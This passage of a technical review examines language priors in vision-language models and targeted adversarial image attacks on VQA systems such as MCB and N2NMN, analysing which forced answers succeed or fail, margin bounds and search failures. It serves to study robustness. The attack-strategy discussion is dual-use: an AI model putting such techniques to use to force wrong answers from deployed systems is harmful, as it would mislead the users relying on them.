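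They therefore ask each model every question twice, once without the image and once with it. Call the two answers a_B (for "blank") and a_V (for "visual"), and the correct answer a*. The prior adherence rate (PAR) is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its blank answer:

PAR = (items where a_B ≠ a* and a_V = a_B) / (items where a_B ≠ a*)

Filtered accuracy is the accuracy on the same items, leaving out those that the model got right without the image. The third measure, visual information gain (VIG), is the change in the log-odds of the correct answer:

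VIG = ln[ p_V(a*) / (1 − p_V(a*)) ] − ln[ p_B(a*) / (1 − p_B(a*)) ]

(The full formula adds a tiny constant, 10⁻⁷, to each numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

In the green banana example, the model gives "yellow" 90 percent and "green" 5 percent without the image. If adding the image lowers "yellow" to 55 percent and raises "green" to 40, the VIG is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.5, which means the image multiplied the odds of "green" by almost 13. The item still counts as adherence because the model answers "yellow".

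Now suppose this is one of five questions. The model gets one of the others right without the image, so that question drops out. On the remaining four, it keeps its blank answer twice, gives the correct answer once and switches to a different wrong answer once. Its PAR is 50 percent and its filtered accuracy is 25 percent. If it also answers the dropped question correctly with the image, its ordinary accuracy is 40 percent, which overstates how well it resists its prior.

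Ma and colleagues tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Prior adherence rate (%) | Filtered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 59.5 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1 | 21.5 |

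Even the best of these models kept its blank answer in about a quarter of conflicts, though all of them predate the leading models of December 2026. The models adhered most to scientific and mathematical expectations. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. When asked what he wrote, most models answer 114.

In five of the six open model families that Ma and colleagues tested, PAR falls with every increase in size. In the sixth, it falls from 62.8 to 36.8 percent and then levels off. These results are evidence against their conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their priors. Their VIG results, which they could compute only for open models, support it better. InternVL3-78B had the highest average VIG, 12.8, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the correct answer by several hundred thousand. It still kept its blank answer in 37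 percent of conflicts, so a model can have a high average VIG even when many images fail to change its answer.

Methods that reduce the language prior can still remove too much. Training Qwen3-VL-8B with a penalty for answers it favours without an image reduced PAR from 42.7 to 32.1 percent, but cut accuracy on the reasoning benchmark MMMU-Pro from 55.9 to 41.9 percent. Ma and colleagues instead trained the model on descriptions of rare facts that contradict its strongest priors, which reduced PAR to 35.1 percent without that loss of accuracy.

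Like VQA-CP, ViSiP-Bench tests the choice between answers that all fit the question, because its rules require every option to be relevant. A PAR of 26 percent therefore does not measure how strongly GPT-5.5 would avoid answering "seven" to a question about colour.

### Telling a prior from poor vision

A model that can't make out the colour of the bananas has nothing better to go on than its prior, and PAR counts this as adherence too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, tried to rule out such explanations with a sequence of tests. In one item, the image shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model must show that it:

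1. knows the statue normally holds a torch;
2. recognises the statue in the image;
3. accepts the sword when a text description also mentions it;
4. accepts the sword from the image alone.

Only the last test measures the language prior, and it counts only if the model has passed the others. This condition can change how models compare a good deal. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both passed the last test on about 21 percent of all items, but among items where they had passed the earlier tests, LLaVA passed it on 42 percent and InstructBLIP on 15 percent. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 comparison, reached 90 percent. The vision test is rather weak, because a model can pass it by recognising the statue without noticing the sword, and VLind-Bench would still attribute its failure on the last test to the prior.

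Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, asked models to fill in the disputed detail itself. In their example, a caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They measured the prior as the probability of the model's text-only answer divided by the combined probability of that answer and the correct one. Higher scores were associated with fewer correct completions in all five models tested.

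Fang and colleagues then examined cases where a model kept its wrong text-only answer when given the image. In 93 percent of these cases, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?", for which the correct answer was always "yes". When the correct answer was "no", as in "Are the women playing volleyball?", it was right only 16 percent of the time. The first result suggests that the model detected the evidence in the image and overrode it, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern. Vankadaru and DuTell report that such a tendency accounts for most of the text-only answers that three LLaVA models give to yes-or-no questions.

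Vankadaru and DuTell used odd images, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They kept only the conflicts in which the model preferred the expected answer without the image. Eleven open models chose the image's answer over the expected one in 64 to 82 percent of these cases. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with cropped images. These models kept the image's answer in 83 to 91 percent of cases when the crop showed the unexpected object, but in only 30 to 51 percent when it showed a random region of the same size.

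Models were less likely to answer according to the image when the prior was stronger, and the effect was statistically clear on ten of the eleven open models. The effect also seems to be causal, because when Vankadaru and DuTell added words to the prompt that strengthened or weakened the prior, the answers of three LLaVA models moved in the predicted direction. But the strength of the prior and the clarity of the image together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation in whether answers followed the image or the prior, so even a good measurement of the prior poorly predicts a model's answer about a particular image.

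## Which answers the attacks failed to reach

Xu and colleagues attacked MCB and N2NMN with four sets of targets that differ in how well the answer suits the question and how often the two occur together in the VQA data.

| Set | Targets | Source images | Attempts per model | Success on MCB (%) | Success on N2NMN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 plausible but false answers, one for each image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
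| VQA-A, popular half | 3,000 common pairs | 5 | 15,000 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| VQA-A, rare half | 3,000 rare pairs | 5 | 15,000 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| VQA-B | 5 common and 5 rare pairs | 5,000 | 50,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Nonsense | 100 answers of the wrong type | 5 | 500 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

The VQA-A figures are averages over its five source images. The attacks succeed slightly less often when the pair is rare, and almost never when the answer is of the wrong type.

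### Plausible wrong answers

For the Gold set, Xu and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random and chose a question for each that both models answered correctly, replacing the photograph if they couldn't find one. They then picked an answer that made sense for the question but was false for that photograph. In one of their illustrations, the model is asked "What color is the traffic light?" and answers "green" for the original photograph but "red" for an altered version that looks the same.

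Their attack and the Carlini-Wagner baseline both succeeded on every Gold target, so neither MCB's attention nor N2NMN's modular design prevented plausible wrong answers. Succeeding on all 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, so a few plausible answers might be hard to reach.

The transfer rates between the two models (79 and 60 of 100 images) also come from the Gold set. They are high for targeted attacks, since an earlier study of image classifiers, which Xu and colleagues cite, found that almost no targeted images made for one model worked on another. But the Gold set contains no hard targets, so this test could not show whether the same targets are hard for both models.

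### Popular and rare pairs

The VQA-A set has 6,000 question-answer pairs. Xu and colleagues first removed answers that occurred fewer than three times, because many of these were typing errors such as "kitten" for "kitchen". They then made 3,000 popular pairs from the 1,000 most frequent questions and the three most frequent answers to each, and 3,000 rare pairs from the 1,000 least frequent questions and the three least frequent answers to each. For every pair, they used the same five randomly chosen photographs to try to force the answer to the question.

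Most of the questions are unrelated to the photographs, and the model would give some of the target answers without an attack. For example, "no" is a popular answer to "Is it raining?" and is true of most photographs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether each target was false for each image, and they used the large sets mainly to look for failures. The success rates on these sets therefore overstate how often the attack changed an answer, but the recorded failures are still valid.

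Combining the popular and rare halves gives success rates between 94 and 96 percent for each photograph and model. The failures were concentrated on certain pairs, as the results of the new attack show:

| Pairs | Failed on all five images (%) | Failed on some (%) | Succeeded on all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, MCB | 1.6 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| Popular, N2NMN | 1.4 | 0.3 | 98.3 |
| Rare, MCB | 6.0 | 5.1 | 88.9 |
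| Rare, N2NMN | 3.9 | 9.9 | 86.2 |

Of the 3,000 rare pairs that the attack tried to force on MCB, 180 failed on all five images, far more than chance would produce. Attempts to force a rare pair failed 8.3 percent of the time. If each had failed independently at that rate, about one pair in 250,000 would have failed on all five images. Xu and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the target and much less on the source image.

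The conclusion fits MCB better than N2NMN. Pairs that failed on every photograph accounted for 72 percent of the failed attempts on MCB's rare pairs, but only 49 percent of those on N2NMN's. The rest of N2NMN's failures involved pairs that the attack could force from at least one other photograph. The attack's success rate on rare pairs also varied more between photographs for N2NMN (90.0 to 93.8 percent) than for MCB (91.2 to 92.1 percent).

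The popular pairs that failed were among the least frequent in their half of the set, so Xu and colleagues suspected that low frequency in the training data caused the failures. The way they built the set makes it hard to separate low frequency from a poor fit between question and answer. A question like "Is it raining?" has two ordinary answers, so its third most frequent answer must be something odd. In the rare half, both the question and the answer are unusual, and the rarest answers people gave are often the ones that fit the question worst. One rare pair matches the question "Why is the man wearing a head covering?" with the answer "navy".

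### Ten targets on 5,000 images

Five photographs are too few to establish that the source image hardly matters. For VQA-B, Xu and colleagues picked ten pairs at random and tried each on 5,000 photographs:

| Question | Target answer | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| What room is this? | bathroom | popular |
| What sport is this? | baseball | popular |
| What is the man doing? | skateboarding | popular |
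| What is the man holding? | frisbee | popular |
| Is it raining? | no | popular |
| What vegetable can be seen? | carrot | rare |
| What is the fence covered with? | net | rare |
| What does the blue signs represent? | handicap | rare |
| Why is the girl standing there holding two objects? (shortened) | playing wii | rare |
| Who manufactured this plane? | japan | rare |

For each model, nine of the ten pairs worked on every photograph and one worked on none. On MCB the exception was "playing wii", and on N2NMN it was "japan". (The first version of the paper, *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?* (2017), counts a single success for "japan" among the 5,000 photographs.)

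The results were almost perfectly uniform across the 5,000 photographs, which presumably differed in their objects, colours and layout. This is much stronger evidence than VQA-A gives that the source image matters little, though only for these ten pairs. Ten pairs are almost useless for estimating how common hard targets are, since one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. VQA-A has thousands of pairs and gives a far better estimate.

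Each model's hard target was easy on the other model. The attack made MCB answer "japan" for all 5,000 photographs and N2NMN answer "playing wii" for all 5,000. So how hard a pair is depends on the model. The two models differed in architecture and in training data, since MCB also learned from Visual Genome, another collection of images with questions and answers. Either difference could explain why the attack failed on different pairs for each model.

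N2NMN answered "china" to the question about the plane for most of the altered photographs, but never gave the target answer, "japan". Both are countries, so a preference for a certain type of answer cannot explain the difference. MCB mostly answered "yes" to the question about the girl, which doesn't fit a "why" question. The attack's target was "playing wii", which does fit, but the attack failed to produce it.

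### Answers of the wrong type

The pairs in VQA-A and VQA-B all come from the dataset, so at least one person gave each answer to its question. The nonsense set has no such restriction. Xu and colleagues selected 100 questions of five types, beginning "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" and "Where". They listed the answers that make sense for each type, such as "silver" for a colour question, and paired each question with an answer from another type's list. They tried to force each answer using the five photographs from VQA-A.

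Of the 500 attempts, 39 succeeded on MCB and 23 on N2NMN. The Carlini-Wagner baseline did slightly worse, with 34 and 19. On the Gold set, where the target answers were plausible, the attack succeeded every time against the same two models with the same budget. The drop from 100 percent to below 8 is by far the largest effect in the paper and the main evidence that incompatible answers are hard to reach.

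The experiment is weaker evidence that N2NMN is harder to attack than MCB. The five attempts on one pair tend to succeed or fail together, so the experiment is closer to 100 independent tests than to 500. Success rates of 7.8 and 4.6 percent correspond to about eight and five pairs out of 100, and a gap of three pairs could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues describe N2NMN as only slightly more resilient. They also rely on the lower adversarial probabilities of the altered images made against it, a metric that is not always consistent with the success rate.

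One attack failed to make the model answer "partly" to the question "What animal is next to the man?" "Partly" could answer a question that begins with "Is", but it is not an animal. After the attack, the model's top answer had a probability of only 0.042. None of the next four could have been more probable, so at least 79 percent of the probability was spread over answers outside the top five.

The attack removed nearly all of the model's confidence, though we might have expected the model to stay confident in a sensible answer such as "dog". This is what the attack's objective would produce if it could lower the probabilities of other answers but could not raise the target's. The objective lowers whichever other answer is currently most probable, so the distribution becomes flatter. By the end, the target, "partly", needed a probability of just over 4 percent to become the top answer, and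 the search still could not reach that. On the Gold set, the target's probability was almost always above 70 percent.

The attack failed in its stated goal but still did a good deal of damage, because a user who asked about the animal would have received a guess. A failed targeted attack does not show that the model still works on the altered image.

### Three kinds of failure

The failures fall into three groups, and a language prior explains some groups better than others. The first group is answers of the wrong type, such as "partly" when the question asks for an animal. These answers make up the nonsense set and account for its very low success rates. A model that has learned what type of answer each question calls for would give them a low probability for any image.

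The second group consists of rare pairs whose answer is of a suitable type, such as "japan" for the maker of a plane. Rarity raises the risk of failure, but the attack still succeeded from all five photographs for more than 86 percent of rare pairs. If a prior is responsible here, it must be a preference among answers of a suitable type, such as "china" over "japan".

The third group consists of near-synonyms that the scoring counts as failures. The supplemental material to *Fooling Vision and Language Models* gives the models' answers to three rare questions on the five photographs:

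| Question | Target | MCB after the attack | N2NMN after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the people there for? | festival | "festival" on all five | "parade" on four, "festival" on one |
| Where is the boy's shadow? | to left | "left" on all five | "left" on all five |
| Why is the man wearing a head covering? | navy | "yes" on three, "safety" and "costume" on one each | "yes" on four, "military" on one |

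On the unaltered photographs, the models had said the shadow was on the ground, a court or a kite, among other things. The attack changed all ten answers to "left", and all ten count as failures under exact matching. Xu and colleagues regard these attacks as essentially successful and say the same of "military" for "navy". "Parade" for "festival" is more doubtful, though it is closer in meaning than "kites" or "tennis".

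Exact matching therefore makes the models look more robust than they are. Without a count of near-synonyms, it is impossible to tell how many of the roughly 1,200 failed attempts on each model's rare pairs produced a near-synonym of the target. The problem could also affect the nonsense set. If the target for a "how many" question was "silver" and the model answered "gray", the attack would have forced an answer of the wrong type but still counted as a failure.

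The question about the head covering is another case where an attack produced answers of the wrong type by accident. The question began with "why", but seven of the ten altered images made the models answer "yes". Xu and colleagues interpret this as confusion. "Yes" is one of the most common answers in the dataset, so the models may default to it when the evidence for other answers is weak. In that case, some incompatible answers would be easier targets than others.

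Another result in the same supplement suggests that a target can be hard to reach even when the model receives no question. In one set of attacks on the captioning model DenseCap, 17 attempts failed, and the target in all 17 was "white clouds in blue sky", an ordinary caption. DenseCap receives no question, so expectations about which answers suit a question could not have caused these failures. DenseCap might still have a prior over captions, but the failures are a reason not to attribute every hard target to the question.

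### The answer-frequency experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the language prior more directly. They reasoned that if a model rarely gives a certain answer to a question, an attacker will find that answer harder to force. To check this, they chose the question "What sport is this?" and proceeded in four steps:

1. They asked each model the question about 5,000 unaltered photographs.
2. They counted how often the model gave each answer, which is its answer frequency.
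3. They took one of the five photographs from VQA-A and attacked it with each answer in turn as the target.
4. They ranked the answers by the adversarial probability they had reached, and plotted this together with the answer frequency.

The attacks could force every answer that a model had given at least once, usually with a probability above about 0.1. Answers the model gave more often tended to reach higher probabilities, though Xu and colleagues say frequency and probability align only loosely.

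*On the Flip Side* (2018) reports that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41 percent of the questions in the original VQA dataset that begin "What sport is". This skew toward one answer evidently did not protect the models, because the attack could still force answers that they had given for only one photograph in 5,000.

N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, and many of MCB's extra answers had nothing to do with sport. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to N2NMN's question-specific networks, and suggest that MCB may answer from the image when the image and the question don't match. They conclude that N2NMN has the stronger language prior and gives an attacker fewer answers to target.

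The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion. It covers one question and one source image, and it reports no correlation coefficient, so "loosely" is hard to interpret. A more serious problem is that the plot includes only answers the model had given at least once, all of which were reachable. If the theory is right, the hard targets are answers the model never gives, and the plot leaves those out. It therefore supports the claim that answers the model sometimes gives are reachable, but not the claim that answers it never gives are unreachable. Only the second claim would explain the failures or show that N2NMN has fewer reachable answers.

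Answer frequency is also an imperfect measure of a language prior, because it depends on what the photographs show as well as on the prior. A model that had no prior and recognised every sport perfectly would still answer "tennis" often if many of the photographs showed tennis. Running the model without an image would have come closer to measuring the prior.

The results for MCB also complicate the idea that answers incompatible with the question are hard to force. MCB gave some irrelevant answers for unaltered photographs, and the attack could force every answer MCB had given, so the attack must have been able to force some irrelevant ones. For MCB, at least, whether the attack can force an answer seems to depend more on whether the model ever gives that answer to the question than on whether the answer makes sense. Training usually makes senseless answers rare, but a model that has learned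 the question's requirements badly still gives some.

### Later tests on other models

Most later studies could not have repeated the nonsense test, because they don't choose the wrong answer in advance. The attack by Sharma and colleagues was untargeted. *VQAttack* (2024) counts an attack as successful if the model's answer is not among the correct ones. *QAVA* (2025), which attacks generative models such as InstructBLIP, measures how far their VQA scores fall. These results don't show whether an attacker could have made a model answer "seven" to a question about colour.

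The closest repetition is by Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*. They changed only the background pixels and left the rest of the image as it was. They compared targets from the same category as the model's original answer with targets from a different category. Their models were N2NMN and the MAC network, whose name stands for "memory, attention and composition". On 1,000 image-question pairs from CLEVR, a dataset of scenes made up of simple geometric objects, they obtained these success rates:

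| Target answer | N2NMN (%) | MAC network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 100 | 100 |
| Different category | 22.3 | 73.9 |

The attacks on N2NMN could produce every answer of the right type but failed to produce most others, the same pattern that Xu and colleagues had found. This confirms their result with a different dataset and a different attack. The success rate for answers of the wrong type was almost five times the 4.6 percent in the original nonsense test, even though the attacker could alter only part of the image. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

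The MAC network is much less protected than N2NMN. Under the same attack on the same dataset, it gave the chosen answer of the wrong type in almost three quarters of cases. Answers from another category were harder to force on both models, but how much harder depended heavily on the model. Question-and-answer statistics describe the dataset, so they cannot alone explain a gap of more than 50 points between two models tested on it. Chaturvedi and Garain offer an explanation specific to N2NMN.

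The supplementary material for *Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise* shows the MAC network correctly answering "2" when asked how many things were metal cylinders or metal blocks, then answering "7" for one altered version of the image and "red" for another. N2NMN also gave answers of the wrong type for real photographs. For the question "How many people are in the photo?", its answer changed from "1" to "6" for one altered image and to "brown" for another. Answers of the wrong type were therefore possible on the VQA data too, although the abstract reports a high success rate there only for targets of the same category.

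Chaturvedi's doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (2022), summarises this work as showing that VQA systems are easily fooled into giving answers of the same or a different category. The word "easily" fits the results for the MAC network but hardly fits those for N2NMN, where the attack success rate was 22.3 percent.

Exact matching may have lowered that rate as well. In one example, the question asked for an object's colour and the target answer was "cube". N2NMN answered "cylinder", so the attack missed its target, but it did make the model name a shape instead of a colour.

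## Why incompatible answers should be hard to reach

Xu and colleagues state as a principle that existing attacks will probably fail to produce a target answer that is incompatible with the question. They attribute these failures to training, which teaches a VQA model to give answers relevant to the question. The claim covers only existing attacks, so a better one could still succeed.

Incompatible answers should be hard to reach partly because a VQA model's answer depends on the question as well as the image, and the attacker cannot change the question. Training doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since an image classifier also learns to give relevant labels, and attackers can still make it label almost any image an ostrich.

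### The argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The question alone gives incompatible answers much lower scores than compatible ones.
2. The attacker can change the image but not the question.
3. An image change within the perturbation budget can shift the scores only so far.
4. For an incompatible answer, the gap is larger than that shift.

If all four are true, no image within the budget will make the model give the incompatible answer.

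The gap arises during training. Each training example raises the score of the correct answer and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability. Colour questions therefore raise the scores of "blue" and "brown" when those answers are correct, but only ever lower the score of "seven", which is never correct. The decreases shrink as the probability of "seven" approaches zero.

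This mechanism depends on which answers appear in training, not on what they mean. Training would lower the score of a colour that never appeared as an answer, just as it lowers the score of "seven", unless the model learned to treat that colour like other colours.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. On a photograph of a dog, a classifier also scores "ostrich" well below "dog", and a small change to the photograph can shift the scores by only a limited amount. Attacks on classifiers succeed because that shift is larger than the gap between the scores. The argument therefore holds only if the question makes the gap too large for the attacker to close.

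### The margin condition

Let r be the model's leading answer on the source image x, and let t be the target. The gap between their scores is

g(x) = z(r) − z(t)

The target has to outscore every other answer, including r, so the attack can succeed only if it brings the gap below zero. Suppose the gap changes by at most L for each unit of distance between the images:

|g(x*) − g(x)| ≤ L · d(x*, x)

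An image within the budget B is at a distance of at most B, so

g(x*) ≥ g(x) − L · B

If g(x) is greater than L · B, the right-hand side is positive, so r still scores higher than t on every image within the budget, and no search method can find a successful attack.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this result for targeted attacks on classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On a graph of the gap against distance, the curve cannot fall below a straight line drawn from its starting point with slope −L, so the attack cannot succeed before that line reaches zero, at a distance of g(x)/L.

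In an invented example with a budget of 20 and an L of 0.35, an attacker can shift the gap by at most 7. If the gap starts at 10, at least 3 will remain, so the leading answer will still be at least 20 times as probable as the target.

If the gap starts at 5, the condition no longer rules out success, but it doesn't guarantee success either. L is the steepest possible slope, and the gap may fall that fast only over a short distance. A third answer could also overtake both r and t.

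Successful attacks give a lower bound on L. Suppose a plausible wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, against 90 percent for the correct answer, and an attack raises it to 70 percent at a distance of 10. The gap falls from 6.8 to −0.8 or lower, so L must be at least 0.76 for this pair of answers. The starting probabilities are invented, but the final probability and the distance are in line with the attacks of Xu and colleagues. Over the full budget of 20, L · B would be at least 15. With the same L, the condition would rule out "seven" only if the leading answer started more than four million times as probable as "seven". But L can differ between pairs of answers, and the score for "seven" may respond less to the image.

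L is hard to determine for a large network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the available methods. The method that needs the least computation multiplies together the most that each layer can magnify a change, which usually gives far too high a value. ResNet-152, which supplies the image features for both MCB and N2NMN, contains 50 residual blocks, each of which adds the output of some layers to their input. Even if those layers never magnified a change, each block could still double it, and the product for all 50 would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With an L that large, a gap of 10 would guarantee nothing of practical use.

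Exact methods restricted to images near the source work only for small networks. Weng and colleagues estimate the steepest slope from gradients sampled near the source image. This works on large networks but, as Luo and colleagues note, gives no formal guarantee. Generative models add another difficulty because standard self-attention has no finite L that holds for all inputs.

The margin condition shows how a target could be impossible to reach. Xu and colleagues' experiments do not establish that it holds for any of their hard targets, because they measured neither L nor the initial gap for those targets.

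### How the question and the image combine

The argument is simplest if the question and the image make separate contributions to each score, which the model then adds. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analysed models of this kind, which take two types of input, such as sound and video. They proved a lower bound on the change an attacker needs when attacking only one input. Applied to an attack on the image, and leaving out a constant, the bound is

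(image's contribution to the gap + question's contribution to the gap) / (steepest rate at which the image's contribution can change)

A stronger preference from the question increases the numerator without changing the denominator, so the attacker needs a larger change. In the example with a gap of 10, the question might contribute 8 and the image 2. The 8 could represent a preference for colours over numbers. If the question contributed only 3, which could represent a preference for one colour over another, the gap would be 5 and the attack might succeed.

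The same bound implies that a model is easier to attack through an input it relies on heavily, if that input is easy to disturb. Yang and colleagues use this to explain their results on a dataset of video clips with sound. Attacks on the sound reduced accuracy more than attacks on the picture, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to make models robust.

MCB and N2NMN do not simply add the two contributions. MCB approximates the product of every image feature with every question feature. In N2NMN, the "describe" module multiplies the two element by element, according to the formula that Hu and colleagues give:

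scores = W₁ (W₂v ⊙ W₃q)

Here v is the vector of attention-weighted image features, q is a vector computed from the question, the W's are learned weights, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. For a given question, W₃q is a fixed list of factors that strengthen some image features and weaken others. If a colour question sets the factors that matter for "seven" close to zero, changing the image will hardly affect the score for "seven".

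The question can therefore reduce L as well as widen the gap. With a gap of 5 and an L of 0.35, the target might be reachable, because L · B is 7. If the question reduced L to 0.2, L · B would be 4 and the target would be out of reach, even with the same gap. A language prior measured without the image might be a poor guide to which answers are hard to reach, because it doesn't capture how strongly each score responds to the image.

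N2NMN's "count" module restricts the attacker in another way, because its only input is the attention map. In Hu and colleagues' CLEVR model, that input consists of 152 numbers: the attention weights for a 15-by-10 grid, plus their maximum and minimum. An attacker who wants this module to answer "red" has to change where the model attends.

### Failed searches

A successful attack at a distance of 8 proves that a change of that size is enough, while the margin condition can prove that it is not. A failed attack proves neither, because the search may have missed a suitable image.

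AutoAttack is a set of attacks that researchers run together, so that one can succeed where another fails. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a defence that seemed to keep 20.4 percent of a classifier's answers correct under a gradient-free attack. With twice as many queries and ten random starts instead of one, the same attack reduced the figure to 8 percent on a sample of 500 images. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that many defences had only made gradient-based attacks fail, and that stricter tests later broke them. It proposes six indicators for detecting when an attack's search has gone wrong.

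A large gap can itself cause a search to fail. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examined an untargeted, single-step gradient attack. The gradient averaged 2.07 on images where the attack succeeded and 0.03 where it failed. The classifier was so confident on the second group that the loss was almost flat, which left the attack with no useful direction. A black-box attack, which should have been weaker, reduced accuracy further.

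The objective of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem at the output because it acts directly on the gap between the two scores. The gradient can still shrink further back in the network, for example in the attention weights. If a model splits its attention between two regions, a small change shifts the split in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the weight on one region. This product is 0.25 when the weights are equal and about 0.001 when one region has 99.9 percent. The gradient would then give almost no indication that moving the model's attention might help the attack.

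Xu and colleagues have better evidence than a single failed search, because they tried several attack methods and random starts, and for two of the hard targets they started from 5,000 different photographs. But if a model's gradients were uninformative for a target, all these attempts could fail for that same reason.

The distance at which the failed searches ended would help explain why they failed. If they ended at the edge of the budget with the gap still shrinking, the budget probably stopped them. If they ended well inside it, something else stopped them. Xu and colleagues report only an overall average distance, which was below 10.

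### Answers that no image can produce

The last layer of a model sometimes makes it impossible for an answer to outscore all the others. That layer usually computes each answer's score as w · h, where h is the vector of features it receives and w is the answer's weight vector. If the target answer's weight vector is the average of three other answers' weight vectors, its score is the average of their scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so at least one of the three answers will always score at least as high as the target, whatever the image.

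*Stolen Probability* (2020) proved the general result for language models. A word can never be the most probable if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors (the set of all their weighted averages). This can easily happen when there are many more words than features, but with enough features a vector will normally lie outside the hull.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 language and translation models for words that a model can never rank first. They began with a fast search for features that would put each word first. A failed search doesn't prove that a word is impossible, so they then used linear programming, which either finds suitable features or proves that there are none. Only 13 models, all for translation, had impossible words, and these were mostly rare and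 noisy vocabulary entries.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that even two features can be enough to give the most likely word its correct probability. This is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns the weights a model could have, not the weights that training produces. For example, if word vectors are spaced around a circle, each lies outside the convex hull of the others, so each word can be the most likely for some input.

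MCB has 16,000 features for 3,000 answers, so a shortage of features is unlikely to explain its hard targets. Its last layer could still exclude an answer in another way. Fukui and colleagues scale the feature vector to a length of one, which limits how much it can affect the scores. If the layer also adds a constant to each score, as such layers usually do, an answer with a very low constant might never get the highest score. Grivas and colleagues describe this effect. MCB could never give such an answer, so a single case where it did would rule out this explanation for that answer.

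In N2NMN, an answer could be impossible for one question and possible for another. Once the question is fixed, the scores from "describe" depend linearly on the image features, so the method of Grivas and colleagues could test whether any features would make N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" If no features would, no image could, but even if some would, there might be no image that produces them. The results for language models suggest that answers no features can produce are uncommon, since ResNet-152 supplies 2,048 features for about 3,000 answers and many of those language models had far fewer features per word.

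### Rival predictors of failure

A target answer might be hard to reach because it is the wrong type for the question, because it rarely appears with that question in training, or because the model rarely gives it in response. These properties usually occur together, and the original experiments do not separate them.

In the nonsense set, each question is paired with an answer that belongs to a different type of question, so the pairs are incompatible and presumably also almost absent from the training data. The rare pairs in VQA-A all came from people's real answers, and the attacks usually succeeded on them. The much lower success rate on the nonsense set could be due to the wrong type of answer, or to the difference between a few training examples and none.

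One of Xu and colleagues' examples suggests that answer type only partly explains the difficulty. When they tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", its top five answers became "yes", "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", none of which is an animal. The attack overcame the model's bias toward animals, but "partly" still ranked below other answers that were just as unsuitable. "Yes" is far more common in the dataset than "partly", so how often an answer appears across all questions may also matter.

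How often a model gives an answer doesn't establish how hard that answer is to reach, either. A model that never gives an answer on 5,000 ordinary photographs might still give it on as many as one in 1,700 photographs like them. More importantly, an attacker isn't limited to ordinary photographs. Calculated changes fool classifiers far more effectively than random noise does, so a model's behaviour on typical images is a poor guide to its behaviour on the most unusual ones.

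Experiments on text also show that an improbable output can be easy to reach. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that would make language models produce a chosen next token. Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. However, their attacker could add any words, while an attacker who alters an image has to stay close to the original. The result supports their conclusion that a low initial probability does not guarantee that an output is out of reach, but it does not contradict the margin condition.

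Comparing MCB with N2NMN doesn't isolate the effect of the language prior, because Xu and colleagues' copy of MCB was also trained on Visual Genome. Fukui and colleagues took about a million extra examples from that dataset, which includes many questions that begin with "who" and "why". These may have helped MCB learn "japan" as an answer to "Who manufactured this plane?", an answer that attacks could not force N2NMN to give. But the target that was hard to reach on MCB was an answer to a "why" question, so the extra data did not make all such targets easy.

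### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would be to train MCB and N2NMN on the same data and control which answers appear with which questions. For example, researchers could remove every colour question whose answer is "purple", but keep "purple" as an answer to other kinds of question. They could also add several hundred colour questions with the answer "seven", all using photographs that share a visible mark, so that the models could learn when to answer "seven". They would then attack both models with "purple" and "seven" as targets, starting from photographs without the mark.

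| Target for a colour question | If the type of answer matters most | If frequency with the question matters most |
|---|---|---|
| "purple", with its examples removed | Easy | Hard |
| "seven", with examples added | Hard | Easy |

The result for "purple" would be easier to interpret than the result for "seven". Adding examples of "seven" would change the answer's frequency, but it might also teach a model that numbers are acceptable answers to colour questions.

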